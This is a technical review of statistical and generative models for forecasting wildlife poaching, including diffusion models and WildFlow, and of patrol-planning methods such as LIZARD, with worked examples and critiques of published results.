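Simple models can represent more than researchers have usually used them for. One extension is a mixture of adversary types. The survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) notes that parks and fisheries face several adversaries at once, so a mixture suits them. A modeller could give each type its own SUQR weights and estimate how common each type is. In the two-area example, one type prefers A, the other prefers B, and each is active in half the months.

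The model reproduces the truth exactly if it draws a type once a month for the whole park. If it instead draws one separately for each snare, the two types average out and the forecast goes back to ten coin tosses. The records must also show which snares belong to the same month's activity, which is hard when a snare may have been in place for weeks.

Gaussian processes already link cells. The covariance between the hidden scores of cells *a* and *b*, after some patrols, is

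k(a, b) − **k**ₐᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**k**_b

which is the variance formula with a second cell in it. Suppose two cells each have a kernel value of 0.6 with a patrolled cell and 0.5 with each other, and the noise variance is 0.25 as before. After one patrol, the variance of each is 0.712 and their covariance is 0.5 − 0.36/1.25 = 0.212, a correlation of about 0.3. Xu and colleagues' planner uses only the variance of each cell.

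This covariance describes uncertainty that cells share, so it would not capture the effect of a gang that comes and goes. To capture that, the modeller can add a second kernel that links cells only within the same month. The usual kernel is never negative, so it cannot express that snares in cell A mean no snares in cell B. A modeller who suspects this pattern has to add it to the model explicitly.

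A log-Gaussian Cox process suits counts better. It gives each place a hidden score from a Gaussian process, raises e to that score to get the expected number of snares, and draws the actual number from a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events. The counts can't be negative, and neighbouring cells with high scores produce clusters. The forecast for one cell can have a long tail, which suits the road cell, but it still has only one peak. *Point process models for predicting the spatial distribution of rhino poaching activity* applies models from the same broad family, which treat incidents as points on a map, to Kruger National Park in South Africa. It criticises some earlier poaching models for ignoring spatial variation and others for overfitting and being hard to interpret.

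Logistic regression can also include a spatial random effect, which is an extra term for each place. The model estimates these terms from the records and ties each one to those of neighbouring places. If one term covers a whole valley and changes every month, the model can represent the gang that snares all ten cells or none. If the term varies widely enough, it is nearly always so high that every cell has snares or so low that none does.

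| Limit | Where it comes from | Remedy without a generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts for each cell | How researchers used the models | Covariances of a Gaussian process, spatial random effects |
| Too few features | How researchers used the models | Add terrain, season and past finds |
| Missed interactions and thresholds | Linear models | Added terms, trees or a Gaussian process |
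| Negative counts | Normal distributions | Log-Gaussian Cox process |
| One peak for each cell | Normal distributions and Cox processes | Mixture of adversary types |

The first two limits apply to the comparison in *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security*. Its linear regression and Gaussian process forecast the number of snares and other finds in each cell separately, using only last month's patrol effort in the cell and the total in its neighbours. Two cells with the same values for both therefore got the same forecast, even if one was by a waterhole and the other in dry scrub. The diffusion model also used only patrol effort, but it received a group of 20 connected cells at once, so a forecast could draw on patrols beyond the immediate neighbours. Any advantage it had could just as well be due to this extra information as to its expressiveness. Kong and colleagues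 later gave all their models the same environmental features, and logistic regression was often competitive.

Each of these extensions makes the model slower to fit and harder to check, and the modeller has to guess in advance what kind of structure to add. If poachers have dozens of overlapping habits that nobody has identified, a generative model could in principle learn them without such guesses, but the records of a park with a few hundred finds are unlikely to show those habits.

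### Evidence of distinct patterns in real poaching

There is good evidence that different illegal activities follow different patterns. At Queen Elizabeth National Park, Critchlow and colleagues fitted separate occupancy models to six kinds of activity. Commercial poachers, who hunt elephants, hippos and buffalo, concentrated along rivers and lake edges, in places with many target animals and little plant growth. Non-commercial poaching, mostly snaring for bushmeat, was spread across the park. It had no clear link to animal density and was more common where plant growth was high. Herders with cattle entered mainly across the north-western boundary.

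The plant-growth effect has opposite signs for commercial and non-commercial poaching, so a single linear model of all poaching would combine two opposite effects into one estimate. With 1,589 records of non-commercial poaching and 241 of commercial poaching, the model would mostly describe non-commercial poaching, such as snaring. But rangers can usually tell a snare from a shot elephant, so a park can fit a separate simple model to each activity, as Critchlow and colleagues did.

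*Illegal Harvesting within a Protected Area* shows similar differences in the Sebitoli area of Uganda, where researchers mapped 1,661 illegal acts of nine types in 2015 and 2016. About three-quarters involved plants. A third of the snares were in the north-east, where a tea company has camps at the forest edge. The odds of finding signs of hunting in the north-west were 0.28 times those in the north-east.

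*Elephant poaching in space and time* reports that the areas of Kenya with the highest risk of elephant poaching shifted from the south-east to the west between 2002 and 2012, while the Tsavo region stayed dangerous throughout. This shift is a reason to use recent records, but it does not require a forecast with two peaks.

The argument for generative models depends on poachers sometimes doing one thing and sometimes another under the same conditions. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* illustrates this with invented examples, in which ten snares are spread over three areas as (3, 4, 3) or as (0, 0, 10). Its synthetic data also have two patterns by design, because one of two random neural networks, chosen separately for each cell, sets the level of poaching there. Because the choices are separate, the data do not represent a gang that moves between areas.

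One of Critchlow's colleagues observed that individual poachers have highly personal areas of operation, which is the best hint in the Ugandan work that poaching in different cells may be linked. If so, a gang that stopped work for a month would end poaching in several cells at once. Critchlow and colleagues also found that the environmental features predicted poaching poorly and that the spatial random effect explained much of the pattern. They thought complex interactions between features were plausible but "too complex to estimate given the noisy data available". A flexible model trained on similar records would face the same noise.

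Park records could provide a direct test. Kuiper (2025) used methods from epidemiology to study when and where 560 rhino poaching incidents occurred in South Africa between 2011 and 2021. Epidemiologists often test whether cases that are close in space are also close in time more often than chance would produce, and park staff could do the same with snares. If rangers search area A one month and area B the next, their finds will alternate even if poachers set five snares in each area every month, so the test must compare months in which rangers searched both areas about equally. It should also allow for known causes such as season. If poachers move to the rivers every dry season, their snares will follow two patterns, which one term added to the model can explain.

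### What flexibility costs in data

Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, compared SUQR with a far more flexible model of poachers, which assumes little more than that similar patrol plans provoke similar responses. They used 655 attacks recorded in Queen Elizabeth in 2012, split the records at random into training and test data 100 times, and measured how far the log probability of the test attacks fell short of the ideal. In one of the worst splits (the 99th percentile of error), the shortfall was 2.90 for SUQR, 2.47 for a version of SUQR with a separate value for each cell, and 2.15 for the flexible model. The flexible model therefore gave the attacks that occurred roughly twice the probability that SUQR did.

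This suggests that SUQR is too simple for real poachers. However, random splits of one year's records are an easier test than forecasting the next year, because both halves cover the same season and the same gangs. On data from an online game, with 16 patrol plans and about 40 attacks on each, SUQR beat the flexible model.

The mathematical bounds in the same paper support this conclusion. For standard SUQR, the number of attacks needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells. For the flexible model, the bound contains the term T^(T+1), where T is the number of cells. This term is 81 for three cells and 100 billion for ten. These bounds cover the worst case, and the flexible model did well at Queen Elizabeth with far less data, but they show how quickly the amount of data needed can grow.

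Sinha and colleagues also explain why a model can forecast well and still produce a bad plan. If every record comes from months when rangers followed the same patrol plan, a model can predict attacks under that plan almost perfectly without showing what poachers would do under a different one, which is what the planner needs to know. More records of the same plan do not help. Rangers have to vary their patrols, whether the model is a diffusion model or SUQR with three weights.

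*Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents* (2020) shows how a planner might collect such varied records. In a simulated park of 25 cells, the rangers start with no knowledge of the poachers, then repeatedly try a patrol strategy and learn from the poachers' response. They use a kernel, as in a Gaussian process, to apply what they learn from one whole strategy to similar ones. The rangers end up guarding cells with many animals near the poachers' starting point, without being told where that is.

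## Training a diffusion or flow-matching model

A diffusion model learns the pattern of poaching from examples, so the modeller does not have to guess its form. It starts with a random number for each cell and adjusts the numbers in many small steps until they resemble a month of real records. Each run produces one possible month, so a few hundred runs approximate the joint distribution over all the cells.

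### How a diffusion model works

In the earlier example, a gang sets ten snares in either area A or area B each month, so a month's record is either (10, 0) or (0, 10). To train a diffusion model on such records, a program first spoils them. At each step it adds a little normally distributed noise to both numbers:

zᵗ = zᵗ⁻¹ + β × noise

Here z⁰ is the real record and the noise has variance 1, so each step adds variance β². After *t* steps the total noise variance is V = tβ². Once V is large enough, the noisy record hardly depends on which area had the snares.

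To create a new record, the program runs this process backwards from pure noise. At each step it needs an estimate of the record hidden under the noise. Suppose the current numbers are (7, 4). The chance that the original was (10, 0) is logistic(10 × (7 − 4) / V), and the best guess is the average of the two possible records, weighted by their chances:

| Noise variance V | Chance that the original was (10, 0) | Best guess at the original |
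|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | (5.7, 4.3) |
| 25 | 77% | (7.7, 2.3) |
| 4 | 99.9% | (10.0, 0.0) |

With a lot of noise, the best guess is close to the average, which is five snares in each area. As the noise shrinks, the best guess settles on one area.

The score is the best guess minus the current numbers, divided by V. It points towards the places where noisy records are more common (formally, it is the gradient of the logarithm of their probability density). At V = 4 it is (0.75, −1.0). One backward step is then

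zᵗ⁻¹ = zᵗ + β² × score + β × noise

If β² is 0.1, the step raises the number for A by 0.075, lowers the number for B by 0.1, and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 to each. About half the runs end near (10, 0), about half end near (0, 10), and almost none end near (5, 5).

In a real park nobody knows all the possible records, so the program trains a neural network to estimate the score. It takes a real record, adds a random amount of noise, and adjusts the network to predict that noise from the noisy record. The network with the smallest squared error predicts the average noise given the noisy record. This determines the average of the original records that could have produced the noisy record, which is the best guess in the formula for the score.

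A conditional diffusion model also gives the network context at every step, such as last month's patrol effort in each cell. If the gang tended to avoid the area that rangers had just patrolled, the network would learn to generate samples near (0, 10) more often after a month of patrols in A.

Every month has a slightly different context, so the training data usually contain only one record for each context. A network flexible enough to fit the data perfectly would return that record every time it was sampled for that context. Samples vary only because the network treats similar contexts alike, and how much it does so depends on its design and on when training stops. In small parks, which have few records, the variation may reflect these choices as much as the poachers' behaviour.

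### The first diffusion model of poachers

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* applied this method to records from Murchison Falls between 2010 and 2021. Each example gives the number of signs of illegal activity that rangers found in each of 20 connected cells in one month. The paper used 532 examples for training, 62 for validation and 31 for testing. The only context was patrol effort.

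The score network is a graph network with three layers. In each layer, every cell combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, so information can travel three cells in one pass. The middle layer alone has more than 16,000 weights, while the training groups contain 10,640 cell counts. The implementation adds noise in 1,000 steps and shrinks the record slightly at each one, until about 0.6% of the original value remains. Training went through the data 5,000 times.

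The team compared the model's forecasts with those of two simpler models:

| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 24.40 |
| Gaussian process | 24.21 |
| Diffusion model | 23.46 |

The diffusion model's error is 3.9% lower than linear regression's and 3.1% lower than the Gaussian process's. Both differences are larger than the reported spread, which is 0.04 for the Gaussian process and 0.07 for the diffusion model. But that spread presumably comes from repeating the training, so it does not measure how much the result depends on which 31 groups were in the test set.

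The errors are puzzlingly large, because the team limited the diffusion model's output to between 0 and 3 finds per cell. If the real counts were also in that range, no forecast could miss by more than 3, and the mean squared error could not exceed 9. Either some cells had many more than three finds, or the team added up the squared errors over the 20 cells in each group, which would make the error about 1.2 per cell.

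If some counts were very high, a few cells could account for nearly all of the diffusion model's advantage over linear regression. The 31 test groups contain 620 cells, so the total advantage in squared error is 0.94 × 620 = 583. Raising the forecast from 1 to 3 in three cells with 50 finds each would reduce the squared error by 576.

The team's choice of groups may also have helped the diffusion model. At each time step, they took the 20 cells with the highest counts and grew a group around each one, always adding the neighbour with the highest count. If these were the counts of the month being forecast, as the description suggests, each group stretches towards the finds, and its shape reveals part of what the model has to forecast. A graph network can use this shape, but a regression that forecasts one cell at a time cannot. A planner could not form groups this way because next month's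 counts would not be available.

To score the diffusion model, the team drew 500 samples for each test group and averaged them, so any gain is only in predicting the mean. A plain graph network trained on squared error would predict the mean directly, in one pass instead of 500 runs of 1,000 steps each. The team did not include one in the comparison, although doing so would have shown how much of the gain came from processing 20 cells together.

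### How flow matching works

Flow matching also turns random starting points into realistic records, but along smooth paths with no fresh noise on the way. A network learns a velocity for every position and every time *s* between 0 and 1, and a sample moves according to

dψ/ds = v(ψ, s, context)

To train the network, a program draws a starting point ψ⁰ and a real example ψ¹ and places a point on the straight line between them:

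ψˢ = (1 − s)ψ⁰ + sψ¹

The velocity along that line is ψ¹ − ψ⁰. The program trains the network to predict this velocity from ψˢ, *s* and the context, again by minimizing the squared error.

For example, in area A alone, the snare count is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and starting points come from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 5. At the halfway time, a line from 3 to 10 and a line from 13 to 0 both pass through 6.5, with velocities 7 and −13. The network cannot distinguish them there, so it learns their average velocity, weighted by how likely each line is. A start at 3 is about 3.3 times as likely as a start at 13, so the average is 0.77 × 7 − 0.23 × 13, or about 2.4.

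Samples that follow these average velocities end up in the right proportions, even though none of them follows any one of the straight lines. The path adds no randomness, so the starting point alone determines the outcome. In this example, every starting point above 5 ends at 10 and every one below 5 ends at 0.

A diffusion model has to start from normally distributed noise with mean 0, whereas flow matching can start from any distribution. Flow matching also usually needs fewer steps to produce a sample.

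### WildFlow

Kong and colleagues use this freedom in WildFlow, posted as a preprint in August 2025 and later published at the AAAI conference. WildFlow forecasts whether poachers are active in a cell in a given month, starting from a linear model's forecast. It also models detection, because rangers miss much of the poaching.

A forecast goes through these steps:

1. A linear model, trained beforehand, gives each cell a score from its terrain, rainfall, temperature, plant growth and last month's patrol effort.
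2. The program adds a little random noise to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
3. A graph network with two layers supplies the velocities that move all the scores together. Each cell's velocity depends on its own current score and features and on those of cells up to two steps away.
4. The logistic function turns each final score into *r*, the probability that poachers are active in the cell.
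5. The detection part estimates *p*, the chance that a visit finds something if poachers are active, from the cell's features and the kilometres that rangers will walk.

The chance that rangers find anything in the month is then

r × (1 − the chance that every visit misses)

Suppose the linear model gives a cell a score of −2, which is a 12% chance of poaching. The noise moves the score to −1.95 and the flow raises it to −1.15, which is a 24% chance. If rangers plan two visits with a detection chance of 0.2 each, the chance that both miss is 0.64, so the chance that the rangers detect poaching is 0.24 × 0.36, or about 8.7%.

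A flow that starts from the linear forecast has to learn only a correction, rather than the whole mapping that a flow starting from pure noise must learn from the same records. If there are too few records to learn much of a correction, the scores can stay close to the linear forecast.

But the narrow start also limits the variety of the samples. With a score of −2 and noise of 0.1, most runs start at a probability between about 11% and 13%, and all later differences between runs have to come from differences within that small band. To represent the valley of ten cells that one gang either fills with snares or leaves alone, the flow would have to move all ten scores up together or down together. If the direction depended on the average noise in the ten cells, the flow would have to respond to differences of about 0.03. The network could in principle respond that sharply, but it probably won't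 learn to from three years of records. WildFlow's samples are therefore likely to stay close together, and in practice it may work mostly as a flexible correction to a linear model.

### Training in two stages

Flow matching needs real examples to train on, but nobody has observed which cells actually had poachers. Kong and colleagues took their solution from Stable Diffusion, an image generator built by training one network to compress images and then training a diffusion model on the compressed versions.

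The first stage trains two networks together, the detection part and an encoder. The encoder takes a month's records for a group of cells and gives each cell a score for hidden poaching. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the occupancy likelihood from the section on patrol records, summed over cells and months.

In the second stage they freeze both networks and treat the encoder's scores as if they were real examples. The flow learns to move the linear model's noisy scores to the encoder's scores, using only the terrain, the weather and the previous month's patrols. The encoder is not used for forecasting, because its input includes what rangers found in the month being forecast.

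### Scores by park and year

Kong and colleagues tested WildFlow on records from Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth, training on three years and forecasting the next. They compared it with six other models, each with its own linear detection part. The table gives the AUPR for four of those six. The figures are the same in the published paper and the preprint.

| Park | Year | Logistic regression | GP | Graph network | Diffusion | WildFlow |
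|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | 2017 | 0.305 | 0.278 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.374 |
| | 2018 | 0.344 | 0.308 | 0.260 | 0.279 | 0.377 |
| | 2019 | 0.406 | 0.359 | 0.526 | 0.362 | 0.409 |
| | 2020 | 0.421 | 0.401 | 0.366 | 0.439 | 0.473 |
| | 2021 | 0.360 | 0.364 | 0.430 | 0.342 | 0.423 |
| | Average | 0.367 | 0.342 | 0.384 | 0.347 | 0.411 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 2014 | 0.119 | 0.107 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.116 |
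| | 2015 | 0.180 | 0.156 | 0.111 | 0.162 | 0.201 |
| | 2016 | 0.258 | 0.220 | 0.238 | 0.201 | 0.299 |
| | Average | 0.186 | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.155 | 0.205 |

WildFlow has the best average in both parks. In Murchison Falls, it beats the second-best model, the graph network, by 0.027 (7%). In Queen Elizabeth, it beats the second-best model, logistic regression, by 0.019 (10%).

The comparison with logistic regression is the best evidence for WildFlow, which scored higher in seven of the eight years. If the two models were equally good and the years independent, WildFlow would score higher in at least seven years about 3.5% of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than that because neighbouring test years share two of their three training years, so the years are not independent.

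The graph network beat WildFlow in 2014 and by a wide margin in 2019, and the two nearly tied in 2021. But the graph network's scores ranged from 0.260 to 0.526 in Murchison Falls, while WildFlow's were steadier. That is an advantage for WildFlow, because a manager has to choose a model before knowing which will do better that year.

The other flexible models mostly did no better than logistic regression. A standard neural network that treats each cell separately and a transformer, neither of which is in the table, averaged 0.349 and 0.343 in Murchison Falls. Both scored below logistic regression there and in Queen Elizabeth. Plain diffusion beat logistic regression in only two of the eight years. Kong and colleagues conclude that simple models are less prone to overfit such small and noisy data. They attribute the diffusion model's results to unstable training and to its need for more data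 when it uses many environmental features.

There are two reasons for caution about these scores. First, the team again built groups around the 20 cells with the most recorded poaching each month. If they used the test month's counts, a cell's position within its group may reveal something about what rangers found there. Second, the models forecast finds using the actual patrol effort in the month being forecast. That is reasonable, since a planner knows the planned effort, but it gives every model some credit just for ranking heavily patrolled cells above the rest.

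Kong and colleagues also looked at the tenth of cells in Murchison Falls where WildFlow improved most on logistic regression. These cells were closer to a patrol post than the typical cell, and the cells around them had more patrol effort. Kong and colleagues suggest that WildFlow captures poachers moving away from patrols. A simpler explanation is that these are the cells where rangers find signs of poaching. Where rangers never find any, both models forecast a risk near zero, so neither can do much better than the other. The cells where WildFlow did much worse than logistic regression may well be in the same places, so the comparison should include them too.

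### What the ablation shows about expressiveness

An ablation removes one part of a model at a time to see how much it contributes. Kong and colleagues did this for Murchison Falls:

| Year | Logistic regression | WildFlow without the linear start | WildFlow without the detection part | Full WildFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.305 | 0.341 | 0.278 | 0.374 |
| 2018 | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.265 | 0.377 |
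| 2019 | 0.406 | 0.382 | 0.301 | 0.409 |
| 2020 | 0.421 | 0.429 | 0.350 | 0.473 |
| 2021 | 0.360 | 0.338 | 0.290 | 0.423 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.372 | 0.297 | 0.411 |

Without the linear start, the flow has to learn the whole pattern from the records. It then averages 0.372, about the same as logistic regression at 0.367 and slightly below the plain graph network at 0.384. The flow scored higher than logistic regression in three years and lower in two, and in most years the difference was little more than the spread between the flow's own training runs.

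The linear start adds about 0.04, nearly all of WildFlow's lead over logistic regression. It improves the forecast by restricting the model, keeping the flow near a simple answer. The results fit the view that a linear model gets most of the pattern right and a flexible model can usefully correct the rest. They are hard to reconcile with the argument that linear models fail because they are not expressive enough.

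Such a correction does not require a generative model. A modeller could train an ordinary graph network to predict the linear model's errors, as boosting trains each tree on the errors of the earlier ones, or simply average the two models' forecasts. If either method also reached about 0.41, the flow would have added nothing. Kong and colleagues tested neither alternative and ran no ablation for Queen Elizabeth.

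AUPR also does not measure the quality of the flow's joint distribution. It ranks cells by their individual probabilities, so two models with identical per-cell probabilities get the same score, even if only one represents the fact that a gang works the whole valley at once.

Removing the detection part lowers the score by 0.114, far more than removing the linear start does. Without it, the flow does much worse than a logistic regression with a detection part. Some of this drop may come from the scoring method, though. The encoder is not used after training, so only the detection part uses the patrol effort of the month being forecast. A model without it presumably loses the information about where rangers went, as well as any correction for missed snares.

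### The encoder can copy the label

In the first training stage, the encoder receives the label whose likelihood the two networks are trained to maximize, a weakness that does not show up in these scores. The appendix to Kong and colleagues' preprint lists the encoder's inputs for each cell as the terrain and weather features, the month's total patrol effort, and whether rangers found poaching there that month. *Saving Wildlife with Generative AI*, a set of slides on WildFlow by Kong, Wang and colleagues, also shows the month's observations as an input to the encoder.

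Let *m* be the chance that every visit misses when poachers are active. If rangers found nothing in a cell, the likelihood of its record is

(1 − r) + r × m = 1 − r × (1 − m)

If rangers found nothing, the likelihood is largest when *r* is 0, as long as they had some chance of finding poaching. If they found something, the likelihood is *r* times a factor that does not contain *r*, so it is largest when *r* is 1. The best *r* is therefore 1 in cells with finds and 0 in cells without, whatever the detection part does. An encoder can produce this by copying the label and ignoring its other inputs.

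An ordinary occupancy model cannot do this, because it does not take the label as input. It must give the same *r* to all cells with the same features, whether or not rangers found anything there, so it has to treat some empty records as missed poaching.

The earlier example of 1,000 identical cells, where rangers found something on both visits in 12 cells and on one visit in 96, shows how much difference this makes. The occupancy model recovers the true values there:

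| | Occupancy model | Encoder that copies the label |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of cells with poaching | 30% | 10.8% |
| Estimated detection chance per visit | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Log-likelihood (closer to 0 is better) | −447 | −148 |

Copying fits the data far better but gets both quantities wrong. Predicting no poaching in the empty cells fits them perfectly, so the detection part learns only from the 108 cells with finds. Rangers found something on 120 of the 216 visits to those cells, so the estimated detection probability is 0.56.

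If this happens in WildFlow, the second stage trains the flow to forecast where rangers will find something and treats every missed snare as no snare, which the detection part was meant to prevent. The final forecast would then allow for missed detections twice, once in the labels and once when it multiplies *r* by the chance of detection. In the example, it would put the chance of a find at 0.108 × 0.80, or 8.7%, when the real figure is 10.8%.

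The overestimated chance of detection would do more harm in planning. A manager would believe that two visits uncover 80% of poaching when they uncover 36%, and might stop patrolling a cell after two patrols found nothing there.

Copied labels would also fit badly with the flow's narrow starting distribution. Suppose the encoder gives a score of 5 to every cell with a find and −5 to every cell without one. A flow that reproduced both scores in the right proportions would give an average probability close to 10.8%. If its samples instead gathered around the average score of −3.9, the probability would be only about 2%. All these errors can leave the ranking of cells unchanged, so the AUPR could still be high.

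This interpretation is based on the published objective, and Kong and colleagues do not report the encoder's scores. Several things could limit the copying in practice. An *r* of exactly 0 or 1 needs an infinite score, so training stops short of it, and the optimiser also shrinks the network's weights a little at each step. If the encoder is a standard graph network, as its settings suggest, it also blurs each cell's label with those of its neighbours. With links to four neighbours and two layers of averaging, a cell's own find counts for 0.2 in its score and a find next door counts for 0.08. An empty cell beside several cells with finds would then get a fairly high score, which may be sensible because poachers often set snares in clusters. But the amount of blurring depends on the network's design, not on how many snares rangers miss.

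The outputs would be easy to check. If a cell has a 30% chance of poaching and two visits, each with a 0.2 chance of detecting it, find nothing, the encoder should give about 21.5%, as in the section on patrol records. If it gives close to 0 both in such cells and in cells that rangers barely entered, it is copying the zeros in the records.

One remedy is to hide a cell's own label from the encoder and let it use only the labels of neighbouring cells and other months. Another is to add a penalty for departing from a prior forecast. Kong and colleagues do this for the Gaussian process in their comparison but not for the encoder. The simplest remedy may be to drop the encoder, fit an ordinary occupancy model, calculate the chance of hidden poaching in each cell given its record, draw yes-or-no examples from those chances, and train the flow on them.

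## Planning patrols from a forecast, a variance or a parameter range

Rangers leave from a patrol post, have to cross the cells that lie between the riskiest ones, and then have to get back. To turn a forecast into patrols, a planner needs to know which combinations of cells a team can reach, and how much each extra hour in a cell adds.

### From a forecast to routes

Xu and colleagues plan patrols with a program that divides each patrol into time steps, each long enough to cross one cell. It makes a copy of the park map for every step and links each cell to itself and its neighbours in the next copy. A route is a path through the copies that starts and ends at the patrol post.

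For example, a post might be in cell P, which borders cells A and B, and a patrol might last four steps. A and B do not touch, so the useful routes are P, A, A, P and P, B, B, P. The program sends one unit of flow from P in the first copy to P in the last, and the flow can split. If 0.6 of it goes through A and 0.4 through B, the team picks the route through A with probability 0.6, so the flow is a mixed strategy. Over ten patrols, the team spends an average of 10 × 0.6 × 2 = 12 steps in A and 8 in B.

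The program also needs a curve for each cell that relates the chance of a find to patrol effort. The behavioural model supplies the chance at several levels of effort, and the program joins these points with straight lines:

| Steps spent in the cell | Chance of a find in A | Chance of a find in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 30% | 10% |
| 20 | 35% | 28% |

The team has 20 steps to divide between A and B. Spending all 20 in A gives 0.35 expected finds, and spending all 20 in B gives 0.28. Spending ten in each gives 0.40, and no other split does better, so the team should toss a coin before each patrol.

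The curve for B rises faster after the tenth step than before it. An ordinary linear program would count the steep part first and assign 18% instead of 10% to ten steps in B. The planning program prevents this with yes-or-no variables that make it use all of the first part of each curve before the second. These variables make it a mixed-integer program, which takes longer to solve. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the value of the plan stopped improving at about 20 to 25 line segments per curve.

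The objective counts only finds, so a plan that scared every poacher out of the park would score zero. The program also assumes each cell has its own poacher, who responds only to patrols in that cell, so the plan would not account for heavy patrols in A pushing poachers into B.

### Penalising uncertain forecasts

Xu and colleagues subtract a penalty for the variance of each Gaussian process forecast:

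utility = forecast − β × forecast × variance

The variance is first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The planner then chooses a weight β between 0 and 1, which is unrelated to the deterrence coefficient also called β. At β = 0 the planner ignores the variance.

Suppose a team can visit only one of two cells. Rangers know cell A well, and the forecast there is a 30% chance of a find, with a rescaled variance of 0.5. They have hardly visited cell B, where the forecast is 40% and the rescaled variance is 0.75.

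| β | Utility of A | Utility of B | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Patrol B |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.25 | Patrol B |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Patrol A |

The plan switches to A once β passes two-thirds. Variance also rises with planned effort, because the records contain few heavily patrolled cells. The penalty therefore discourages concentrating patrols in one place as well as visiting unfamiliar places.

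Xu and colleagues report that planning with the penalty increases the detection of snares by 30% on average. That figure is the utility of the penalised plan divided by the utility of the ordinary plan, with the penalty included in both. In the example with β = 1, the ratio is 0.15/0.10, a gain of 50%, even though the forecast chance of a find falls from 40% to 30%.

The penalised plan cannot score lower than the ordinary plan in this comparison, because the program chose it to maximise the quantity being compared. On forecast finds alone, it can at best tie with the ordinary plan. The 30% measures how strongly the penalty affects the plan, not a count of snares. The field tests did not compare planned routes either. They gave rangers areas to visit and checked the forecast.

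The penalty could still increase real finds if uncertain forecasts tend to be too high. A planner who picks the highest forecasts out of thousands will pick many that are too high, especially in cells with little data. A well-calibrated Gaussian process corrects for this by pulling uncertain forecasts towards the park's average. With such a model, the 40% for cell B already allows for the lack of data, and avoiding the cell would reduce finds.

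The ratio is more useful for deciding whether to reduce the uncertainty, as Xu and colleagues also suggest. If it is close to 1, the uncertainty hardly affects the plan, so there is little point in reducing it. If it is much higher, the plan depends on places that rangers barely know, and a few patrols there could be valuable for the information they provide as well as for what they find.

### Patrolling to learn

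A planner who always avoids uncertain cells never learns whether they were worth visiting. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (Xu, Bondi and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in Bajo Madidi, a part of the Bolivian Amazon that became a national park in 2019, where illegal loggers work but rangers have no past records to learn from. In a simulator built from real poaching data, a planner who relied only on past records needed six years of them to protect the ten most important of 100 cells.

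The researchers first considered sending patrols wherever the forecast was most uncertain. Conservation experts objected that rangers cannot spend time purely on gathering data while poaching and logging continue, so the researchers developed LIZARD, a method meant to find snares and gather data at the same time. It treats the problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to decide how long to keep trying new ones.

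LIZARD gives each cell, at each level of effort, a score:

score = share of patrols with a find + √(3 ln *t* / 2*n*)

Here *t* is the number of days so far and *n* is the number of patrols in that cell at that effort. The second term adds a bonus that is large for cells rangers have rarely patrolled. Each day, an integer program picks the cells and effort levels that give the highest total score within the time the teams have.

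The bonus alone would send rangers to many cells where they find little, so LIZARD also assumes that cells with similar terrain have similar rates of finds. The table shows three cells after 400 days with one team. Cells A and B have such similar terrain that their rates can differ by at most 0.1, while C's terrain is very different from theirs.

| Cell | Patrols | Patrols with a find | Share | Bonus | Score from the bonus alone | Score in LIZARD |
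|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 90 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| C | 80 | 32 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

With the bonus alone, the team would go to B, where only two of 20 patrols have found anything. Because A's score is 0.47, LIZARD limits B's score to 0.57, and the team goes to C instead.

LIZARD uses old finds to estimate each cell's rate but ignores the number of old patrols when it calculates the bonus. Rangers have usually visited the worst trouble spots most often, so if LIZARD counted those visits, these spots would start with almost no bonus and the rangers would spend their first weeks in cells that they had good reason to avoid.

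Xu and colleagues tested LIZARD in simulations with 25 or 100 cells, using rates of finds learned from Srepok's records and 50 days of past patrols. They scaled scores so that 0 is a fixed plan based on those past patrols and 100 is the best possible plan. LIZARD scored 57 to 80 after 200 days and 71 to 93 after 500. A bandit method that did not use similarity between cells scored 26 to 50 after 200 days and 49 to 68 after 500. MINION, an earlier method designed for green security, did worse than the fixed plan in every setting.

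These simulations suit LIZARD because the simulated rates rise steadily with effort, as the method assumes. They also leave out travel between cells. Their biggest simplification is that the poachers never react to patrols. If the poachers in C noticed the rangers on day 401 and left for good, a team following the formula above would search C on another 32 days without a find before moving elsewhere.

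### Regret and the double oracle method

A planner needs a model of deterrence to allow for poachers' reactions, but the evidence for the model's coefficients is weak. The planner can give each uncertain parameter a range and look for a plan that does reasonably well across those ranges.

A plan's regret is how much worse it does than the best plan the park could have chosen if it had known the truth. Suppose the poachers prefer either the river or the road, and the park loses more animals if they prefer the road, whatever the rangers do.

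| Plan | Animals left if poachers prefer the river | Animals left if they prefer the road | Regret, river | Regret, road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol the river | 90 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Patrol the road | 50 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

A planner who wants the best result in the worst case would patrol the road, which saves at least 30 animals, compared with at least 20 at the river. But patrolling the road saves at most 10 more animals than patrolling the river, and could save 40 fewer. A planner who minimises the largest regret would therefore choose the river, where the regret is at most 10. Patrolling the river with a probability of 80% and the road with 20% reduces the largest expected regret to 8.

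A real park has far too many possible plans to list. The double oracle method starts with a small table like this one and adds plans and possible truths only when they matter. It treats planning as a game against an imaginary opponent, called nature, that picks the truth with the highest regret:

1. Solve the game for the current table. The defender patrols the river with a probability of 80%, and nature chooses "poachers prefer the river" with a probability of 20%.
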